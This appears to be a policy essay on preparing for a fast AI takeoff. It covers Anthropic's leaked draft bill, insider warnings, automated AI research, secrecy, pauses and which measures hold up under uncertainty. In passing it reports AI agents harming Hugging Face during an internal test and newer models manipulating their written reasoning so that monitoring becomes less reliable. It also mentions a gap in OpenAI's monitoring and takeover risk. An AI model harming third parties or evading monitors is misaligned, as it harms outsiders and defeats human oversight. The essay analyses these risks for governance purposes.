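On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft AI safety bill, which gave its critics new grounds for criticism. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws.

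Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) noted that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But the angriest reaction came from people who share the company's fears. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government would be unable to enforce rules on everyone.

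Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read the bill more favorably. He called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress had already introduced. He thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they feared that a president would abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

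Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put ideas the company had published in June into legal language and that only a few congressional offices had received it. He promised to change the sections on state laws. Mowshowitz was not satisfied (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), but he thought a later response from Amodei was better (*AI #191*).

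Critics disliked what the draft said as well as how Anthropic had circulated it, so publishing it would not have prevented the argument. But within days of the leak, they had found problems that the company agreed to fix. Anthropic could have had that help earlier by publishing the draft, without making its allies wonder what else it was telling Congress.

### An insider turns to the public

Jacob Coxon chose the opposite course when he resigned from Anthropic in September. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear privately. He said his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time", and he objected to a private company starting such a gamble from its internal chat. He said Anthropic's staff were well aware of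 the danger but convinced they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Some of his former colleagues supported him in public. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that employees' concern tended to increase with seniority (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Marks and Evan Hubinger both kept their jobs, so an insider doesn't always have to choose between private influence and a public warning.

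Coxon had to persuade people who might think he was advertising. Fortune (2026) reports that skeptics had seen earlier warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

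A simple calculation shows why that sacrifice helps. Suppose a listener gives a 50 percent chance that a company's leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe. If sincere leaders would issue a warning 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 60 percent, a warning raises that chance to 60 percent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)). If the listener then discovers secret lobbying and decides that insincere leaders would warn just as often as sincere ones, the chance falls back to 50 percent. Suppose instead that 10 percent of sincere employees would give up their stock to warn the public, but only 1 percent of insincere ones would. A resignation like Coxon's then raises the chance that the employee is sincere from 50 to 91 percent.

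A sincere forecast can still be wrong. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what racing would lead it to do. He also thought some colleagues were excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia helped justify pushing ahead.

His posts reached far more people than earlier warnings. They drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg partly credits public anger about data centers. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity prices. These answers suggest that many people were ready to hear criticism of the industry. But someone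 can oppose a data center because of their electricity bill and have no opinion about a takeoff, and the survey questions don't measure whether people trust AI companies or would support slowing down.

Lichtenberg adds that a belief, true or false, can spread simply because people keep hearing it. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. Support gained this way could also disappear quickly if the predicted danger didn't arrive on time.

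### Does private influence work?

Defenders of insider strategies can point out that companies will show unreleased systems only to people they trust. Some information, such as an unrepaired security flaw or a method for making a pathogen, also has to stay private for a while. An engineer who finds a problem may be able to get it fixed within days, while a public campaign could take months and make managers defensive. METR and Redwood Research used private access to find the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

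It is harder to show that private influence has changed policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who completed the program had stayed in policy or public service. That shows the program builds careers, but not that it improves laws. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report very large training runs to the government. RAND's influence was quick and important, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. By October 2026, Congress had not passed a federal AI law.

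Public pressure has sometimes worked quickly. Nolan attributes the August training pauses partly to the open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. These employees had influence because they were insiders, but they used it in public. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month, so the letter's effect is uncertain.

This comparison probably underrates private influence, because a company that quietly abandons a dangerous plan rarely announces it. However, outsiders have no reason to give anyone credit for successes they can't check. Efforts to preserve private influence may also be one reason safety advocates lack public support. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that many funders avoid supporting public campaigns because they fear losing influence with the companies.

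### Keeping access without hiding it

Most benefits of private access don't depend on hiding that the access exists. An official can have a frank conversation with an expert even if the public knows who paid the expert, and an evaluator can protect a company's secrets while publishing its own contract.

| Kind of access | What can stay private | What the public should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
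| Outside staff in a government office | Confidential work for the office | Who pays them, how much, and the funder's ties to AI companies |
| Proposals to lawmakers | Frank discussion of the options | The written proposal and who received it |
| Evaluation inside a company | Customer data, model designs and unrepaired flaws | The evaluator's funding, its findings, and any limits on what it may publish |
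| A safety employee's advice to managers | Most day-to-day discussion | Serious unresolved risks, with protection for employees who report them |

These disclosures could lead a lawmaker to avoid a useful adviser whose funder is unpopular, or a company to tell evaluators less because it expects them to publish everything. Delaying some disclosures would reduce these problems. An evaluator could wait to publish a flaw until the company had repaired it, and a lawmaker could publish an outside group's draft when introducing a bill based on it. In a fast takeoff, though, the information could be useless after a three-month delay, so evaluators and companies would need to agree beforehand on which findings the public must hear immediately.

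Investors are another reason for candor. Nolan notes that AI companies preparing to sell shares must describe their risks, which might include existential ones, in a prospectus. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. If its executives now describe a danger much more strongly to colleagues than to investors, they risk a lawsuit and damage to their reputation.

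## Can acting on the expectation make takeoff faster and less governed?

Preparing for a fast takeoff could help cause one. It could also make the takeoff less governed, meaning that fewer people outside the developer can see, check or stop what is happening. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a closely inspected national project might speed AI up and still be better governed than a private company. A company that hides slow progress escapes oversight without speeding anything up.

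### Automating AI research first

The most direct way to speed up a takeoff is to put staff and chips into AI that does AI research. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI aims its research at recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly develops its own successors, because he and his colleagues believe this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but the company gives that lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

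Companies would have reason to do much the same work for profit alone. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so an AI that could do their job would be valuable even if progress never accelerated. The Information called such an AI a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. OpenAI's own reasons, given in *Research acceleration* (2026), include cheaper AI, help with alignment and better defenses against dangerous systems.

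The expectation has more effect on how urgently a company pursues the goal. A company that expected steady progress could let a rival automate research first and copy the results a year later. If it expected an explosion, it would fear that a year's delay could leave it behind for good. Pachocki's remark about staying at the frontier fits this fear. He also wrote that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily what the field should do together, so his company is competing to do something he hesitates to recommend to everyone.

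OpenAI has therefore documented its choice, but how much the expectation of a fast takeoff drove it is a matter of judgment. A better test would be whether the company gives chips to automated research even when customers would pay more for them. OpenAI reports that by mid-August agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organization, but it doesn't report what the chips running those agents could have earned elsewhere.

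### Pooling chips in one project

People who expect a fast takeoff sometimes want to merge the leading companies, and a merged project would have more chips than any one of them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. In that paper's scenario, one lab's takeoff lasts 18 months, and growth in its stock of chips doubles its research capacity every year. If four equal companies merged at the start, the length of the takeoff in months, *T*, would satisfy

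2 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

The right side is the total research input the takeoff requires, and the 2 on the left is the gain from merging. The solution is about 11 months.

This result comes from a model in which Gan assumed the relation between chips and speed rather than measuring it, and the formula leaves out the months that rival companies would need to combine their staff and software. A merged project could also use its chips for something other than speed. But the congressional commission that recommended a national program in 2024 wanted one in order to race, so that project would probably have gone faster.

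### Cutting human review

As AI speeds up research, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. If an experiment takes nine days of research and one day of human checking, skipping the check makes the work only 11 percent faster. If AI then does the research ten times as fast, the whole experiment takes 1.9 days, and skipping the check makes it more than twice as fast. A developer in a close race would therefore find it hard to resist skipping the check.

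The claim that companies will give in to the temptation to skip review is a conjecture. GovAI lists little or no human oversight among the risks of automated research, but doesn't claim that companies have already chosen it. OpenAI's account of 2026 suggests the opposite so far. People stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, and people still set the research priorities. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. But OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and the temptation will be stronger once its agents no longer need so much help.

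Review can also weaken without anyone deciding to cut it. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating it. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more. If he is right, a developer will have to either slow down or continue with systems it can't check.

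A rule requiring human approval would help only if the approval were meaningful. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. A manager who approved a hundred changes an hour might satisfy the rule without understanding any of them.

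### Why hidden progress looks sudden

Secrecy can make a takeoff look more sudden than it is. If a developer uses each system privately for a while before releasing it, the progress that outsiders can't see is

release lag × pace of progress

At the normal pace, a six-month lag puts outsiders six months of progress behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same lag puts them behind by what would normally be five years of progress.

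| Release lag | Normal pace | Three times normal | Ten times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years |

These figures assume that the faster pace has lasted for the whole lag. If a developer with a six-month lag reached ten times the normal pace only two months ago, outsiders are 24 months of normal progress behind, four from the first four months and 20 from the last two.

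Outsiders can fall further behind a developer even if it becomes no more secretive. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, estimate that companies already use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. If progress ran at ten times the normal pace, a company that now waits six months to release a model would have to cut the wait to about 18 days to keep outsiders only six months of normal progress behind.

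Developers who expect an explosion also have reasons to lengthen the lag instead, such as fear of theft or government intervention. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the government might want secrecy for military reasons. These are guesses about future behavior. Companies have become less open about their methods since 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training recipe, as *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes. But commercial competition could explain that change.

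Secrecy mainly weakens governance. If officials learn about a developer's capabilities only from its released products, they will be making rules for systems the developer has already replaced. Secrecy doesn't speed up the hidden research, and it may slow researchers elsewhere who could have used the results.

### Can a pause cause a jump?

Opponents of a pause argue that restraint can also produce a fast takeoff. *Cruxes for overhang* describes an overhang as the gap between the computing power developers use for training and the larger amount they could use if allowed. During a pause on training, factories would keep making chips and researchers might keep improving algorithms, so developers could advance very quickly once the pause ended.

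*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, predicted that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. Bostrom included the overhang in a 2026 list of ways a pause could go wrong, and added that society would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, who thinks humanity is not ready to build superintelligence, also accepts that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race.

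Gan's scenario shows how large the jump might be. The lab's chip count doubles every six months whether or not it is training better models, so a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start resumes with four times as many chips. Its takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, the same as if four companies had merged. The pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months.

A shorter takeoff is not necessarily more dangerous in this model. Each month with a powerful system in use adds risk, and so does each increase in capability. The early pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the lab then spends less time with its most dangerous systems. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because the lab spends that year with a more dangerous system in use.

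But Gan assumes that an increase in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens, and people worried about an overhang deny this. If developers who hurry have less time to test each new system, the early pause could raise the risk as well.

One reply to the overhang argument is that developers wouldn't fully catch up after a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* notes that progress also depends on algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which a pause on large training runs would probably slow. A pause also gains time if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during it. There are few clear historical examples of catching up. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant concluded that overhangs are uncommon, with land speed records as a partial exception.

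OpenAI's experience suggests that much research would continue during a partial pause. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed capacity to other models. One week at one company is weak evidence about a long, industry-wide pause, but algorithms would probably keep improving under a rule that covered only the largest models.

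A government could also prevent the jump by limiting research after the pause. Gan's lab would have four times as many chips, so it could follow the normal 18-month path by giving research an eighth of them instead of half. The rest would be free for customers and safety work. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to ending a pause abruptly than to starting one. But a government that ended a pause because it had lost public support might also lack the support to impose a limit.

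During an international pause, the growing stock of chips makes the agreement harder to sustain even before the pause is due to end. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a country six months behind the leader that might secretly break the agreement. At first it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of growth in chips, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have to pay for closer monitoring to discover the cheating in time. In Gan's example, the agreement becomes too expensive to sustain after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, and matched safety research in both countries, which makes cooperation more valuable, would extend it to 25.5 months. All three durations are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the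 United States and China.

### When belief feeds on itself

People sometimes make a prediction true by acting on it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a rumor that a sound bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. People can also make a prediction false, as when drivers stay home because they heard the roads would be crowded.

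Forecasts that treat AI progress as unstoppable may encourage people to race, because they have little reason to hold back if the same thing will happen anyway. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes such forecasts and notes that surveys on when AGI will arrive probably attract people who already take the idea seriously.

A simple example shows how belief in a fast takeoff could sustain itself. The numbers are invented. Let *b* be the chance of a fast takeoff that developers believe in, *r* the share of developers who race, and *p* the true chance:

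*p* = 10% + 50% × *r*

Suppose one developer in five races for profit whatever it believes, one in five never races, and the other three in five race only if *b* is above 35 percent. Suppose also that developers learn from what they see, so *b* gradually moves toward *p*.

If *b* starts at 20 percent, only one developer in five races and *p* is also 20 percent, so developers have no reason to change their minds and restraint lasts. If *b* starts at 50 percent, four in five race, which makes *p* 50 percent, so racing lasts. A scare that raises *b* from 20 to 30 percent soon fades, but one that raises it to 40 percent starts a race that makes the fear come true, even though the technology is the same. Developers could then correctly say that events had confirmed their forecast.

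Acting on the expectation can make takeoff faster and less governed only if belief affects racing and racing affects the takeoff. If racing could add at most 10 points to *p* instead of 50, developers would always return to restraint. If four in five developers raced for profit alone, *p* would be at least 50 percent regardless of what anyone believed.

Belief could also slow development. Suppose the three undecided developers fear a disaster more than a rival's victory, so they race while *b* is low and slow down once it passes 35 percent. Racing would then raise *b* until they slowed down, and restraint would eventually lower it until they raced again. Warnings would slow development each time, but only temporarily.

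Published models support parts of this account. In both Gan's model of agreements and Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, restraint and racing can each sustain themselves because each side responds to what the other does. Beliefs about takeoff speed don't change in either model. The complete loop, from belief to racing to a faster takeoff and back to belief, is still a conjecture. The last step may be the least certain, because nobody can observe the true chance of a fast takeoff, and developers may learn more from one another's announcements than from good evidence.

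The historical evidence is mixed. Fear of a rival's AI helped create OpenAI, and the charge that safety advocates sped up AI rests largely on such cases. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race. A government that feared another's takeoff enough might also attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. An attack on data centers could delay a takeoff, but it would also destroy the cooperation needed to govern one.

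Others have responded to the same expectation by favoring slower AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which published a dire forecast in 2025, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Pachocki expects rapid self-improvement to be possible and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But rivalry makes such slowdowns difficult. Bostrom also warns that a campaign for a pause could intensify competition by drawing governments' attention to AI's strategic importance.

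### Do technical limits set the speed anyway?

No developer can build a large data center in a few weeks, however strongly it believes in a takeoff. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a very large data center that Meta is building, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. During a takeoff lasting months, the supply of chips would therefore depend mostly on decisions made years earlier. But expectations also influence those decisions. Pachocki says that OpenAI concluded around 2017 that AI improves as developers scale it up, and so sought far more computing power than it had originally planned.

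Developers can redirect their existing chips much faster. In Gan's scenario, half of the lab's chips go to capabilities research. Giving that research all of them would make it about 1.4 times as fast and shorten the takeoff from 18 months to about 14. That speedup is modest compared with the tenfold rise in research productivity that Gan assumes will come from better AI.

That rise is the most uncertain part. Forethought researchers studying a software intelligence explosion argue that developers could find ways around two obstacles, months-long training runs and a fixed supply of chips for experiments. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see today's automation as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Fist and Khan found conflicting evidence even for the newest models. Anthropic's own measurements suggested a faster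 trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. METR estimated in November that AI was nearly doubling the pace of improvement at Anthropic, which supports the faster trend, though for only one company.

Developers' beliefs matter most when an explosion is possible but takes a deliberate effort. They matter less if further discoveries quickly become harder to make, because then even an all-out race won't produce an explosion, or if a single company could start one with the chips it already has, because then restraint by most of the others would only delay it. Gan's earlier model falls between these extremes, with labs finishing the takeoff in 18 months if they race and 69 if they keep to the best common pace, but only because Gan assumed that the technology allows both.

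## Which preparations for a fast takeoff are prudent even if it never comes?

People who reject racing and secrecy must still decide what to do about the chance of a fast takeoff. The best argument for planning around one is that it would leave no time to build anything new, so only earlier preparations could help. If enough is at stake, even a modest chance justifies a lot of preparation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares this to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century. But their argument doesn't depend on that estimate, because they expect much of the preparation to waste little if it turns out to be unnecessary.

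GovAI likewise argues that progress would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Whether they will need these measures is uncertain. Once AI does all AI research, progress accelerates if the return to research effort, *r*, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. GovAI's central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent range for two of them extends below 1. The data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, which may have inflated these estimates.

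If the central estimates hold and nothing else slows it, AI progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. By the same formula, it would be a little under three times as fast after the first year, with most of the acceleration in the last five months. A government that could monitor progress inside the companies might therefore have a year to use whatever it had prepared, while one that relied on released products could miss most of that year.

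### What can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment needs work now, because no other preparation will matter if AI is misaligned, and an aligned AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. People have little reason to search harder for new drugs themselves if AI will soon do it much better, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help govern it.

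Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. The group would then control the more powerful AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Some solutions are also slow for reasons AI can't do much about. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders chosen now may still be in office when a takeoff begins. GovAI gives the example of vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine.

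Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of winning everything, and values power and wealth by the square root of its share, so that each addition matters less than the last. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer gains by sharing. Enforcement would therefore be the promise's weak point, as it is for the windfall clause.

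MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest riskier measures. One is to start the explosion earlier by improving algorithms now, so that fewer improvements remain at its peak. If they are wrong about how much algorithms can still improve, this would speed AI up, and nobody could take the algorithms back. The insurance argument doesn't apply to such a measure, because it could do significant harm even if no explosion would otherwise have come.

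### The measures proposed in 2026

The GovAI paper, which according to Stan was written in a personal capacity, first proposes that governments find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast the AI is improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. They would also report incidents involving internal systems. Auditors could work inside the companies, much as resident inspectors work at American nuclear plants. This information would help show whether an intelligence explosion was coming, and would be useful even if one wasn't.

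The paper also proposes ways to slow or stop an explosion. Governments could set what GovAI calls a speed limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. They could work out with data center operators how to pause particular AI research. They could also require developers to do risky work on networks cut off from the internet.

A speed limit that took effect only when progress passed a set rate would do little harm if progress never reached that rate, whereas a permanent limit would delay useful products, including medicines, during a slow takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. But GovAI admits that it is hard to define exactly when an explosion begins, and a company nearing the trigger would have a reason to understate its progress, so the trigger would also need outside auditors.

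Tools for checking an international agreement may take the longest to build. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, predicts that a deadly accident will push the American and Chinese presidents into direct talks. He says the technology to confirm that China had paused doesn't exist yet. An accident could create the political will for a deal within days, but engineers would need much longer to build the tools.

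Emergency plans and war games are cheaper. The research organization RAND includes "break-glass" plans for crises in a strategy it calls Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes this strategy as spending money now to keep options open. The strategy also aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, so a rival government might welcome its verification tools but fear that aim.

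Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for expecting a gradual takeoff, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake when it matters most (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If the danger turned out to be small, this would be a bigger sacrifice than a reporting rule, though developers could speed up again. But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in two if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

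### An open measure and a secret sprint

An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of preparation matters. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance of happening. An open measure, such as a reporting law, loses 1 in every case and gains 20 if the takeoff is fast, so on average it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = +3. A secret sprint to finish first also gains 20 if the takeoff is fast but loses 10 if it isn't, so on average it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4.

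| Chance of a fast takeoff | Open measure | Secret sprint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −8.5 |
| 20% | +3 | −4 |
| 33% | +5.7 | 0 |
| 50% | +9 | +5 |
| 90% | +17 | +17 |

The sprint is worthwhile only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in three, and some people now think it is. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). Someone persuaded by this forecast might put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50 percent. The sprint would be worthwhile at 50 percent, but the open measure is better until the chance exceeds 90 percent.

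A defender of the sprint can reply that winning is worth far more than a reporting law. If the sprint gained 40 instead of 20, it would be the better choice at any chance above 30 percent. The defender must then show that a hurried, secret project would gain that much, even though haste and secrecy make it more likely to lose control of its AI.

The sprint looks worse if it makes a fast takeoff more likely. Suppose rivals respond by hurrying, which raises the chance from 20 to 35 percent. The calculation used for the table then gives the sprint a value of +0.5, but it leaves out the harm of bringing on a fast takeoff that might not have happened otherwise. If an unprepared world would be worse off by 40 in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, the added 15 percentage points reduce the sprint's value by 6, to −5.5. An open measure that calmed rivals and lowered the chance from 20 to 15 percent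 would be worth +4 instead of +3.

### Four questions for any plan

People who disagree about the chance of a fast takeoff can still compare plans by asking four questions about each:

- Does it help whether the takeoff is fast or slow?
- Can people reverse it when they learn more?
- Would it survive publication?
- Does it leave rivals less afraid?

A plan that passes the first question loses little if the forecast is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027, so in *Quickly, There's No Time* he rejects any plan that needs more time than that. He also rejects any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

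An unnecessary precaution does less harm if it can be reversed. Suppose a speed limit on AI development does 1 unit of harm a year and has a 20 percent chance of producing 20 units of benefit, for an expected benefit of 4. If it lapses after two years, it does 2 units of harm and is worthwhile, provided that the legislature would renew it when a takeoff seemed near. If nobody could repeal it for twenty years, it would do 20 units of harm, which is more than its expected benefit.

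A single leak can ruin a plan that works only while it stays secret, and outsiders can't correct its mistakes. A plan that frightens rivals may also make them hurry, which can turn its apparent gain into a loss, as it does for the sprint.

| Plan | Helps in both cases? | Reversible? | Survives publication? | Leaves rivals less afraid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Yes, theft is harmful at any speed | Yes, the developer can share them later | Yes | Mostly, because it is defensive |
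| Hiding capability levels | No, it removes useful warning | Partly, but the lost time is gone | No | No, they may assume the worst |
| One national project | Doubtful, it concentrates power either way | With great difficulty | Yes | No, foreign rivals have more to fear |
| Private advice to officials | Yes, if the advice is good | Yes | Yes, if funders and written proposals are public | Little effect |
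| Emergency powers | Yes, if they require specified evidence | Only if they expire | Yes, as a law | Yes, if officials can use them only to stop AI |

A plan that does badly on one of these questions can still be worthwhile if it gains enough. For example, people who think competing companies would be worse might support a national project even though it is hard to undo. Guarding model weights does well on all four questions, while hiding capability levels, which is also a form of secrecy, does badly on all of them.

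Whether emergency powers are prudent depends most on their details. A law that let officials pause every developer's most dangerous research would reassure rivals more than one that let a president take over the research and continue it. GovAI warns of a subtler abuse, in which a government uses badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favors.

### Can preparation itself distort policy?

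Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy. They would also object to the calculation about the sprint. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A planner can therefore choose a probability that gives the answer they want.

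Narayanan and Kapoor also think defenses against superintelligence can make ordinary dangers worse. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, those companies gain power over everyone else. More products then rely on the same model, so one flaw affects them all, and fewer researchers have enough access to study the model. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the restrictions will have added these risks to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

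Governments have overreacted to new technology before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

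They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think most of their proposals, including early warning systems, technical experts in government, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Other measures, such as encouraging open models, would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so for now they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

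Their objection applies much more strongly to restrictions on who may build AI than to preparation in general. They want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong, which is close to asking whether a plan helps with or without a fast takeoff. Their list also overlaps with GovAI's on transparency, warning systems and incident reports. Almost all the AI researchers Field interviewed favored transparency, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines". A government can therefore require reports while people still disagree about limits.

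Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from how people deploy it, which would make the speed of progress inside companies less important. The attack on Hugging Face also weakens that assumption, because OpenAI's agents harmed the company during an internal test in July 2026. Better defenses at Hugging Face might have stopped them, but so might an auditor inside OpenAI.

Limits on development are the hardest case. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm is proven, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A speed limit on development would act before harm is proven and might burden people who would not cause it. But a legislature that debates the limit in advance does not bypass normal lawmaking, while a president who faces a sudden crisis without such a law may act by decree.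 Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later. They think governments neglect it because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can issue an executive order alone.

Some of the less demanding measures may be politically possible. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin doubts that Congress can easily pass a strong AI law after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats won about 250 and 56 seats. But he expects both parties to support making companies protect their model weights, and sees signs that they would support whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches" too. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor whistleblower protection and incident reporting,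 so a legislator can vote for those two measures without deciding whether a fast takeoff will happen.
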